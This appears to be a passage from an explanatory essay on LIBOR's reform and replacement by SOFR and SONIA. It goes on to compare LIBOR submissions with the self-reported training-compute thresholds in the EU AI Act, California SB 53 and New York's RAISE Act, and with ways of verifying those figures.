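The findings of lowballing also stand. The Supreme Court described it as established that some banks had deliberately understated their borrowing costs during the crisis. None of the 20 British defendants was on trial for that, because the SFO's indictments all concerned submissions meant to benefit trading. But some of the evidence of lowballing fits the courts' tests better than most trader requests do. The British test is whether the submitter believed his figure, and the Barclays submitter who complained to his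 supervisor in December 2007 said he did not believe the one-month figure he had sent in. Under the American test, a prosecutor would still have to prove that no bank would have lent Barclays a reasonable amount at the rate it submitted, but could start from the fact that Barclays was actually paying a higher rate.

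## Did requiring transaction evidence solve the problem?

The criminal courts had to ask what a submitter believed because his figure often wasn't based on a loan that anyone could check. In 2012 British officials set out to require banks to support their submissions with records of real deals, but banks made too few of those deals. By the end of September 2024 every LIBOR rate had ended, and most users had moved to average rates on a different kind of loan.

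### Wheatley's repairs

Martin Wheatley published his final report for HM Treasury in September 2012, three months after Barclays settled. It set out a ten-point plan to repair LIBOR rather than replace it. Traders and lenders were still using LIBOR about as much as before the scandal, and he feared that a hasty change would disrupt markets and set off lawsuits over existing contracts.

Banks did not have to record the trades behind their submissions, so neither the BBA nor the regulator could easily check one against the other. Wheatley's main proposal was to make banks keep this evidence. They would record the currency, maturity, price and type of counterparty for every relevant deal, and regularly send these records to LIBOR's administrator. They would also keep messages between submitters and traders, and reports of how much each trading desk stood to gain or lose from a change in the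 rate. These reports would show an inspector which way a desk wanted LIBOR to move. Outside auditors would visit every two or three years.

Transaction evidence exists only where banks trade, so Wheatley proposed dropping five of the ten currencies and most of the tenors. His full plan would have cut the 150 daily rates to 20, but 35 remained, covering five currencies and seven tenors.

He also recommended waiting three months before publishing each bank's submission. ICE Benchmark Administration, the company that replaced the BBA, gives two reasons for the delay in *Publication of Unembargoed LIBOR Submissions*. A submitter who wanted to move the average could no longer plan around the other banks' figures from the day before, and a bank had less reason to submit a low rate to look financially sound.

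The delay made it harder for outsiders to scrutinize the submissions. The BBA had published them with the banks' names to hold banks accountable, and both the Wall Street Journal and the economists had relied on them. ICE later removed the names from the delayed figures, so an outsider could no longer compare Citigroup's submission with the price of insuring its debt. Regulators could still see the named submissions on the day, but outsiders now had to trust them to look, and in 2008 regulators had done little with what they heard.

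The other reforms addressed the overseers' lack of power and independence. From April 2013, submitting estimates for LIBOR and administering it were regulated activities in Britain, and knowingly or recklessly making a false statement to set the rate was a crime. ICE took over as administrator in February 2014, with an oversight committee that included users of the rate as well as banks. Wheatley had wanted a private company to run LIBOR because he thought it would have more incentive than a public body to adapt the rate to users' needs.

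The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of national market regulators, applied similar ideas to benchmarks of every kind. Its *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013) contains 19 principles on governance, the quality of the benchmark and its method, and accountability. One calls for data from a competitive market, "anchored" by observable deals between independent parties. This wording left room for judgement. The CFTC had pushed for benchmarks based on actual transactions. A commentator named Lofchie wrote in FindKnowDo's *IOSCO's Final Report on Principles for Financial Benchmarks* that IOSCO had rejected that position, "albeit very gracefully".

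### Deals first, judgement last

Wheatley's guidelines, which closely followed the terms of the CFTC's settlement with Barclays, ranked the evidence for a submission. A bank was to look first at its own deals, then at other parties' deals, then at quotes, and use expert judgement only if it had no transaction data. ICE Benchmark Administration's *ICE LIBOR Evolution* (2018) describes a stricter version with three levels, called the waterfall, which banks began adopting that year.

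At Level 1, a bank submitted the average rate on its own deals since its previous submission, weighted by their size and by how close to 11 a.m. it had made them. In the first section's example, a bank offered $200 million at 5.31% and $500 million at 5.33% could fairly submit any figure in between. If it had taken both loans at about the same time, Level 1 allowed only one answer:

$$\frac{200 \times 5.31 + 500 \times 5.33}{700} \approx 5.324\%.$$

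Each deal had to be worth at least $10 million, and the bank needed deals with at least two counterparties. The lender no longer had to be a bank, and commercial paper counted. Under these rules, the commercial paper sales that the Journal compared with UBS's submission in 2008 could have determined that submission.

A bank without enough fresh deals moved to Level 2. It could adjust the rates on its recent deals for later market movements, or work out a rate from neighboring tenors. For example, if it had deals at 2.30% for two months and 2.40% for four months, it could submit 2.35% for three months.

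If a bank could not submit at Level 1 or 2, it used its judgement at Level 3, following a method it had agreed with ICE. The rules listed the permitted inputs, such as futures prices and brokers' quotes, and excluded anything that might give the bank a conflict of interest. Banks therefore could not take a trader's request into account at any level. But a Level 3 submission was still an estimate, and ICE still averaged the submissions as before.

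### Six loans a day

The waterfall could work well only if most banks used its first two levels. The Federal Reserve counted the deals that might have supported dollar LIBOR in each quarter from the start of 2017 to mid-2018. The table shows the range of the quarterly medians and ICE's limit on how long a bank could keep using an old dollar deal.

| Tenor | Median deals a day, all 16 banks together | Days an old deal stayed usable |
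|---|---|---|
| One month | 5 to 9 | 3 |
| Three months | 5 to 8 | 3 |
| Six months | 2 to 3 | 5 |
| One year | 0 to 1 | 10 |

On a day with six three-month deals, at least ten of the sixteen banks made none, and at most three could have met the two-counterparty rule for Level 1 with that day's deals. The count of deals excluded those at rates more than 25 basis points from that day's LIBOR, so it may be slightly low and could not have revealed a large error in the rate.

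Quarles (2018), a vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, estimated in *Introductory Remarks* to a meeting on replacing LIBOR that about $200 trillion of contracts depended on the dollar rates, but that typical three-month borrowing was about $500 million a day. Some other rates had even less support. Bailey (2017), in *The future of LIBOR*, mentioned a currency and tenor for which about a dozen banks submitted rates every business day, although they had made just fifteen deals of suitable size between them in all of 2016.

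Andrew Bailey, who then ran LIBOR's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, said he did not suspect new wrongdoing and praised the improvements in how banks and ICE ran the rate. But he objected that even the best-run benchmark could not measure a market that hardly existed. The banks were also uneasy about submitting judgements they could not check against their own borrowing. They had good reason, because after the fines a guess that looked wrong could bring in the regulator. Two banks had already left the dollar panel.

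Bailey could legally force banks to stay, but not indefinitely. He asked them instead to stay voluntarily until the end of 2021, after which the regulator would no longer persuade or compel them to stay. He wanted a fixed date because users would otherwise put off changing their contracts. In Switzerland, serious work on replacing another failing rate had begun only after the authorities agreed on an end date for it.

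In 2017, the main argument for ending LIBOR was the lack of the transaction evidence that Wheatley had thought in 2012 could save it. The requirement was still useful because it led officials to collect figures showing how little borrowing the rate represented.

### SOFR and SONIA

The American replacement is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). It measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds in the repo market. In a repo, the borrower sells bonds to the lender and agrees to buy them back, usually the next day, at a slightly higher price, and the difference is the interest. If the borrower fails to pay, the lender keeps the bonds.

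In 2014 the Federal Reserve convened the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC), a group of large banks and other firms. In June 2017 the committee chose SOFR over an unsecured overnight rate. ARRC's *Second Report* (2018) gives the size of the market behind SOFR as a main reason. The deals in that market averaged $754 billion a day in the first half of 2017, while the world's 30 most important banks together typically raised less than $1 billion a day in three-month unsecured loans.

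The New York Fed has published SOFR since April 2018. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, its data at launch came from the Bank of New York Mellon, which handles many repo deals for both sides, and from an affiliate of the main American clearing house. The borrowers submit nothing, so a trader can't email a submitter to ask for a favorable rate.

SOFR is a volume-weighted median. The New York Fed in effect lines up every dollar lent, from the lowest interest rate to the highest, and publishes the rate on the middle dollar. For March 13, 2026, that rate was 3.65%, according to the New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data* (2026). The middle half of the lending was at rates from 3.63% to 3.71%, and total volume was more than $3 trillion.

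Sterling users moved to the Sterling Overnight Index Average (SONIA), which dates from 1997. Like LIBOR, it measures unsecured borrowing. It covers overnight deals of at least £25 million, according to the Bank of England's *SONIA key features and policies*. A 1998 law requires firms to report their deals to the Bank, and each year a senior manager at every firm attests that the firm has followed the reporting rules. On the next business day, Bank staff query unusual trades from 7 a.m. and publish the rate at 9 a.m. Before the Bank widened the range of deals in 2018, test data showed that the wider range would average about £50 billion a day, more than three times the volume under the old definition.

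SONIA is a trimmed mean like LIBOR, but it trims by the amount borrowed instead of by the number of banks. Suppose firms report borrowing £12 billion at 3.94%, £20 billion at 3.97% and £8 billion at 4.00%. The Bank of England drops the £10 billion borrowed at the lowest rates and the £10 billion borrowed at the highest, leaving £2 billion at 3.94% and £18 billion at 3.97%. The average is 3.967%. A firm that borrowed nothing has no effect on SONIA, whereas a bank on a LIBOR panel could affect the rate without borrowing.

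Both rates last only overnight, so a three-month contract has to combine about ninety days of interest. The Bank of England publishes an index that grows each day by the interest earned at SONIA. If the index is $I_x$ at the start of a period and $I_y$ after $d$ days, the yearly rate for the period is

$$\left(\frac{I_y}{I_x} - 1\right) \times \frac{365}{d}.$$

If the index rises by 1% in 91 days, the annual rate is about 4.01%. The borrower learns the total interest due only near the end of the period, whereas with LIBOR it was fixed at the start. Forward-looking versions of SOFR and SONIA use derivatives prices to fix the rate at the start, but the authorities want firms to limit their use of these versions.

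### The last LIBOR

Many contracts could not switch from LIBOR in time. ARRC's figures imply that about $36 trillion of the dollar contracts existing at the end of 2016 would still be running after 2021. Regulators therefore let the main dollar panels continue for another eighteen months, according to the FCA, and made ICE publish a "synthetic" LIBOR for some old contracts. Synthetic LIBOR needed no submissions because it was calculated by adding a fixed margin, about 26 basis points for three-month dollar LIBOR, to a forward-looking version of the new overnight rate.

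| LIBOR rates | Bank panel ended | Synthetic rate ended |
|---|---|---|
| Euro and Swiss franc; one-week and two-month dollar; other sterling and yen rates | End of 2021 | None published |
| Yen: one, three and six months | End of 2021 | End of 2022 |
| Sterling: one and six months | End of 2021 | End of March 2023 |
| Sterling: three months | End of 2021 | March 28, 2024 |
| Dollar: overnight and twelve months | End of June 2023 | None published |
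| Dollar: one, three and six months | End of June 2023 | September 30, 2024 |

### EURIBOR stayed

The euro area, by contrast, kept its bank panel. In 2019 the European Money Markets Institute, which runs EURIBOR, finished replacing the old question about prime banks with a three-level method much like LIBOR's waterfall. In 2024 it abolished the third level, so banks no longer submit rates based on their own judgement. If a bank has too few suitable deals, it uses neighboring maturities or a formula that carries earlier rates forward in line with the market.

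In 2026 EURIBOR is still a trimmed mean of the panel banks' figures, covering five tenors from one week to a year. The formula gives banks little room to distort their figures, but it adds no new information about what banks are paying. When banks make few deals, the published rate therefore depends heavily on older deals and on prices in other markets. EURIBOR's survival shows that a benchmark can continue with little transaction evidence if its administrator removes discretion and its regulators and banks are willing to support it.

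The European Union's Benchmarks Regulation, which has applied to administrators since 2018, gives that support a legal basis. EURIBOR's administrator must have authorization, an oversight body and a code of conduct for the panel banks. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, supervises it. The authorities can compel banks to contribute for a limited time, and regulated firms that use a benchmark must have a plan in case it is discontinued. An amendment has exempted most smaller benchmarks since January 2026, but EURIBOR is officially classed as "critical" and remains fully covered. Britain kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

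### What the new rates don't measure

SOFR contains almost no bank credit risk, because the lender holds government bonds as collateral. SONIA contains very little, because a bank is unlikely to fail overnight. Neither measures what a bank would pay for an unsecured three-month loan, which LIBOR was meant to measure.

This matters to a bank whose borrowing becomes more expensive. Suppose it lends $10 million at SOFR plus 2% and funds the loan at SOFR plus 0.2%, for a margin of $180,000 a year. If investors become nervous and charge the bank SOFR plus 1.2%, its margin falls to $80,000. An honestly reported LIBOR would have risen when banks in general became riskier, so the borrower would have paid at least some of the extra cost. Lenders told ICE that they wanted to keep LIBOR partly for this reason.

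Bailey replied that he found it hard to see why a company or a homeowner should pay more because banks had become less creditworthy. Banks also no longer raised much of their money in the market that LIBOR measured. Derivatives made up about 95% of the contracts tied to dollar LIBOR by value, and many of their users only wanted to bet on or protect themselves against changes in the general level of interest rates. For them, the credit risk in LIBOR was mostly a nuisance.

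Some firms tried to offer American lenders a rate that included credit risk. One such rate, Ameribor, was based on real unsecured loans between members of an electronic exchange. Mondo Visione's *American Financial Exchange (AFX) Announces Record Month* (2018) reports that the exchange's busiest day in March 2018 had $735 million in trading, about a thousandth of the volume behind SOFR. In 2021, Bloomberg launched a larger rival, the Bloomberg Short-Term Bank Yield Index, which used trades and quotes in large banks' short-term debt. Bloomberg closed the index in November 2024.

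British regulators opposed using any such rate to replace LIBOR. In the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024), they warned that dollar versions could bring back many of LIBOR's risks to financial stability. They were concerned about the same shortage of deals. An official quoted in the FCA's *Interest rate benchmark reform* described LIBOR as measuring "the rate at which banks are not borrowing from one another", and a new index of term borrowing by banks would have much the same problem, especially in a crisis.

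### Rigging a rate with real deals

A benchmark based on transactions can still be manipulated by someone who trades in order to move it. Wheatley anticipated this and suggested that the new criminal offence might also cover deals a bank made at artificial prices to influence its own submission.

The best-known case comes from the currency market. Fund managers value foreign investments using the 4 p.m. fix, an exchange rate which at the time came from trades and orders in the minute around 4 p.m. in London. A bank would often agree in advance to buy a client's sterling at the fix. If the bank sold sterling for dollars shortly before and during that minute, and the fix came out below its average selling price, it kept the difference.

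In November 2014 the FCA fined five banks a total of £1.1 billion for failings in their currency trading. On one day the FCA described, HSBC's traders shared information about client orders with traders at other firms and tried to push the sterling-dollar fix down, and the bank made $162,000. The trades were real, so an inspector who checked the fix against transaction records would have found no discrepancy.

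SOFR would be much harder to move in this way, because a manipulator's trades would be counted alongside $3 trillion of other lending. On March 13, 2026, a quarter of that lending, or about $750 billion, took place between the median rate of 3.65% and 3.71%. If that quarter was spread evenly, each basis point contained $125 billion. Each extra dollar borrowed at a high rate moves the midpoint by only half a dollar, so raising SOFR by one basis point would have taken about $250 billion of extra borrowing. Borrowing that much at two basis points above the market would have cost about $139,000 in additional interest for one night.

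The reward for manipulating SOFR would also be much smaller. One basis point of LIBOR was worth $2 million on the Barclays desk's $80 billion position in March 2006. A three-month SOFR contract uses a new rate every business day, so a one-basis-point change for one night would be worth about $22,000 on the same sum.

These estimates are rough because lending is not evenly spread between two rates, and a very large dealer could halve the required sum by raising the rate on its existing borrowing below the median. The forward-looking version of SOFR is more exposed to manipulation because it fixes three months of interest on one day, as LIBOR did, and uses prices from a smaller market.

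## How close is self-reported training compute to LIBOR?

SOFR and SONIA are calculated from actual loans. Under several recent laws on artificial intelligence, a company's legal duties depend on a number it works out about itself, which is closer to a LIBOR submission. The number is training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The laws don't mention LIBOR, and the resemblance is only partial.

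Lawmakers wanted to identify the most capable models early, but capability is hard to measure before a model exists. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use because it has to reserve its chips in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds that training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number that is reasonably easy to estimate. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

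### The lines at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

The main compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

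A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the provider to argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, whatever its compute, and it can fine a provider that fails to give a required notification. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, call for safety measures or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

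California's threshold is ten times higher. The governor signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models.

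New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. The governor signed its final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register with a new state office, which opened its online portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

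| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Must the developer file a compute figure? | Yes, if over the line | No | No |
| Stated margin of error | 30% | None | None |
| Records of the calculation | Method, assumptions, uncertainties | None specified | None specified |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

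The two state laws therefore rely on a developer's estimate without requiring the developer to submit it. The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets out a registration form that covers the company's identity, owners and contacts. It also lets the office require more information and write further reporting rules, so the office could ask for compute figures later. California's act gives no official a specific power to inspect a developer's compute records, though the attorney general could presumably seek them in a lawsuit.

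California and New York both ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. The bans exempt statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. But a developer that wrongly places itself below the compute threshold will usually file no statement at all. Every LIBOR panel bank had to submit a figure each morning, so an official who suspected a bank always had a figure to ask about. An official in California or New York would first have to notice that a report was missing.

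### Two ways to count operations

One standard estimate uses the size of the model and of its training data:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D.$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on. As each token passes through the model, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. In one of the European Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these $P$ should count only the parameters used.

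The other estimate starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the training time in seconds, $H$ a chip's peak speed and $U$ its utilization, the share of that peak it achieves on average. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data from one another, and large runs stop and restart when parts fail, so $U$ is always well below 100%.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 8,000 chips for 40 days. The Commission gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 989 trillion operations per second. Forty days is 3,456,000 seconds, so

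$$C = 8{,}000 \times 3{,}456{,}000 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times U \approx 2.73 \times 10^{25} \times U.$$

For the same chips and dates, two believable utilization rates put the training run on opposite sides of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The estimate is 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 35% utilization and 1.09 × 10²⁵ at 40%.

This looks a lot like a submitter choosing between 5.31% and 5.33%, but after the run the developer has a much better way to find the true figure than the submitter had. Engineers usually calculate utilization by counting the model's operations and dividing by the number the chips could have done at peak speed, so a developer that knows its utilization already knows its compute. If this model has 130 billion parameters and trained on 13 trillion tokens, the first formula gives 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations. The chips must therefore have run at about 37% utilization,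 and the model is just over the threshold.

An assumed utilization can be far from the real one, as one of the Commission's own examples probably shows. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission calculates that a language model with one billion parameters, which took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, used 6.5 × 10²³ operations. By the first formula, a model of that size would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model whose token count the Commission gives. The chips were probably running far below 50% utilization, or doing work that the first formula leaves out.

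### A margin of 30 percent

A provider that notifies the Commission must report its compute to two significant figures and describe how it got the number, including any approximations. It may use any method that, in its own "best judgement", gives an estimate accurate within 30%. The Commission also expects it to document its assumptions and uncertainties. These guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

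For the run at 35% utilization, the margin extends from 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.25 × 10²⁵, which includes the threshold. Under the guidelines, a provider whose estimate is below the threshold should keep tracking its compute during training and afterwards, because later fine-tuning adds to the total. It may also have to notify early if it can foresee that crossing the threshold is reasonably likely. A provider whose estimate is only 4% below the threshold would have trouble arguing that it could not foresee this.

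The 30% margin of error allowed for training compute is much larger than the range of honest LIBOR estimates, which in an active market might be two basis points on a rate of 5.32%, or 0.4% of the figure. But every fraction of a basis point in LIBOR was worth money to somebody, whereas an error in compute changes a developer's duties only if it moves the reported figure across a threshold. The reported figure for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would stay well above the EU's threshold after any error within that margin.

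The words "best judgement" make the test depend partly on what the provider believes, as the UK Supreme Court found with a LIBOR submission. Unlike the British Bankers' Association, the Commission asks for the reasoning in writing. A provider that picked 35% must be able to explain why, and an official can compare the explanation with what the chips did.

Self-reported training compute most resembles LIBOR before training begins. The Commission wants providers to make their first estimate before the main run, when they can only forecast how much compute they will use. This is much like asking a bank what it would pay for a loan it has not taken. Forty days later, however, the provider can replace the forecast with a count of the compute used, whereas a bank that didn't borrow never found out what it would have paid.

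### Which operations belong to training

Most of the remaining judgement is about which compute to include. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, and the Commission's general rule is that providers should include everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers fine-tuning and the compute used for any earlier model whose parameters the developer builds into the new one. The guidelines exclude evaluations, failed experiments that only informed the researchers, and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers.

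Synthetic data, which an AI model writes for use in training, can change the compute total substantially. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in all. The Commission counts all of them, including those used for the discarded tokens, unless the data is publicly accessible. Adding them to the run at 35% utilization raises the total from 9.6 × 10²⁴ to about 1.16 × 10²⁵.

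California and New York count the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Their definitions do not mention synthetic data, so two honest developers with identical projects near 10²⁶ could disagree about whether the law applies to them. Honest LIBOR submitters could similarly disagree about what the BBA meant by "reasonable market size".

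The Commission's definition is far more detailed than the BBA's single question, and it has to be, because developers keep changing how they train models. The guidelines warn that the list of exclusions may change for the same reason. They also exclude the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing one. A distilled model can be more capable than its own compute suggests, so an accurate figure can still be a poor guide to risk. The Commission's power to classify a model on other grounds partly addresses this. LIBOR had the same problem in its last years, when banks reported more carefully on a market that had almost disappeared.

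### What outsiders can estimate

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of AI models with estimates of their training compute. Epoch uses the first formula when a developer has published a model's size and the amount of training data, and the second, with an assumed utilization, when the developer has published the chips used and the training time. For many leading models, the developer has published neither set of details, so Epoch estimates compute from indirect evidence such as test scores, spending or comparisons with similar models.

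Epoch is 90% confident that its best estimates of training compute are right to within a factor of about 3, its middling ones within a factor of 10 and its most speculative ones within a factor of 30. The 8,000-chip run shows how a factor of 3 can arise. An outsider might know the number of chips but only that training took between 30 and 60 days, and might guess that utilization was between 30% and 50%. The total could then be anything from 6.2 × 10²⁴ to 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a more than threefold range that includes the EU's threshold.

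The Wall Street Journal's comparison of LIBOR with the price of insurance against default was unreliable too, but it could detect much smaller discrepancies. The gap it gave for Barclays was about 30 basis points on a rate of about 2.7%. That is roughly a tenth of the submitted figure, far smaller than a factor-of-three error in compute.

A rough outside estimate can still show that a model is far above the threshold. If a developer trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twenty times the threshold of 10²⁵, and never notified the Commission, an estimate that was too low by a factor of 10 would still put the model above the threshold. But such an estimate can't distinguish 9.6 × 10²⁴ from 1.09 × 10²⁵, just as insurance prices couldn't show that a bank had shifted its submission by half a basis point to help a trader.

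Unlike the Journal, outsiders also have no published submissions to compare their estimates with. The Commission must keep confidential what it learns through supervision. It has to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but the law does not require the list to include their compute. New York will publish the names of registered large developers. Outsiders can therefore check whether a name is missing from a list, but they can't check the compute figures. An official panel of scientists may alert the Commission to a model that it thinks poses systemic risk, which gives good outside evidence a formal route to a regulator that can demand more evidence.

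The statistical screens that economists ran on years of daily LIBOR submissions would not work on self-reported training compute either. In June 2025 Epoch counted just over 30 models, from 12 developers, that it believed had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Even if all their compute figures were public, there would be too few to show whether unusually many fell just below a threshold.

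### LIBOR and compute side by side

| | LIBOR before 2012 | Training compute in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What would this bank pay to borrow this morning? | How many operations did training take, or will it take? |
| Room for judgement | Widest when there were no loans | Widest before training, and over what to include |
| Motive | Trading profits; looking sound | Avoiding legal duties |
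| Reporters | 16 banks for dollars, every business day | A small number of developers, occasionally |
| Effect of one false figure | Small, but on every contract using the rate | Full, but on one model |
| Outside check | Named submissions against market prices | Rough estimates, few published figures |
| Records | Often no loan to record | Purchases, bills, logs, power use |

The biggest difference from LIBOR is the records. A training run is an actual event, and it is hard to use 8,000 chips for 40 days without leaving traces in other companies' files. Such a run takes 7.68 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour (an invented but plausible figure), the cloud company would bill the developer about $15 million. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site uses nearly 11 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the developer owns its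 chips, both it and the seller have records of the purchase.

These records set an upper limit on compute without relying on anyone's judgement. Even at 100% utilization, 8,000 such chips with that peak speed could do at most 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 40 days, and they would need more than 14 days to reach 10²⁵. No record could set a similar limit on a bank's answer about a nine-month loan in a frozen market. The amount of compute used in a finished training run has a correct value, at least once a regulator has settled which operations count.

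But bills and meters cannot show what the chips were doing. The chips may have spent part of the 40 days training a different model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. To find out, an inspector would need the training logs, which the developer controls, as the banks controlled their emails. Unlike a LIBOR submitter's opinion, which had to agree with very little, the logs would at least have to agree with the bills, the electricity use and the size of the finished model, which an inspector could examine directly.

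Whether a provider must document its training compute also depends partly on its estimate of that compute. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Act's annexes require this documentation to cover compute, training time and energy use. Providers that release their models as free and open-source are exempt if they meet certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. For these providers, an estimate below the compute threshold for systemic risk can remove the duty to keep the documents an official would use to check that estimate.

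Averaging diluted a single bank's false submission to LIBOR, but if a developer understates its compute by 20%, the figure in the Commission's files is wrong by the full 20%. The damage is narrower, though, since one model may escape duties it should have had, while nobody else's loan payments change. Developers could all understate their compute if they adopted the same convenient reading of what counts as training. An official who compared their figures would then find nothing unusual, as happened when most of a LIBOR panel submitted low rates together.

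The motive is also weaker most of the time. A derivatives trader gained from every small movement in his favor and could ask for another the next day. A developer gains nothing from understating its compute by a tenth unless that brings it under a regulatory threshold, and a developer far above the threshold would have to understate its compute by so much that even outsiders might notice. Avoiding the EU's duties would save some money and staff time, though nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much. A company with €10 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission has had the power to impose such fines for only four months, so nobody knows yet how closely it will check.

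Employees who know about a false figure may be the best source of evidence. The Barclays submitter complained about lowballing, but the public learned of his complaints only four and a half years later. California's new protection for people who report violations of its law covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training logs might not qualify, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

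### Proposals for checking the figure

New York may go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill, introduced at the end of October, that would have state-licensed independent examiners evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators now rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose and on employees who speak up, sometimes sacrificing their careers. He added that outside researchers who investigated a break-in by AI agents in July had only a few days and limited access to company information. Examiners with as little time and access would have trouble checking a training log.

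The bill would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. Spending is easier to audit than compute because every payment has a recipient, although someone still has to decide which payments were for frontier models.

The bill would also let the state limit the compute that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Under the present laws, a developer far above the reporting threshold has no reason to misstate its compute. A cap would make compute reporting more like LIBOR in one respect, because any developer that wanted to train a larger model than the cap allowed would have a reason to underreport. Small errors would matter too. A cap would therefore need much better checks than a threshold that only triggers paperwork.

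California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions in SB 53. One factor it must consider is whether anyone other than the developer could verify that the law covers a model. This may favor measuring chips or spending, which leave records with others, over counting operations.

Some researchers want evidence about training to come from the chips themselves. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep enough information about the run for an inspector to confirm that it produced those snapshots, partly by repeating small pieces of the training. Banks could not have offered similar evidence for their LIBOR estimates, because no one can recreate past market conditions. But an inspector would first have to know which chips to examine,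 so the proposal also involves tracking bulk sales of chips.
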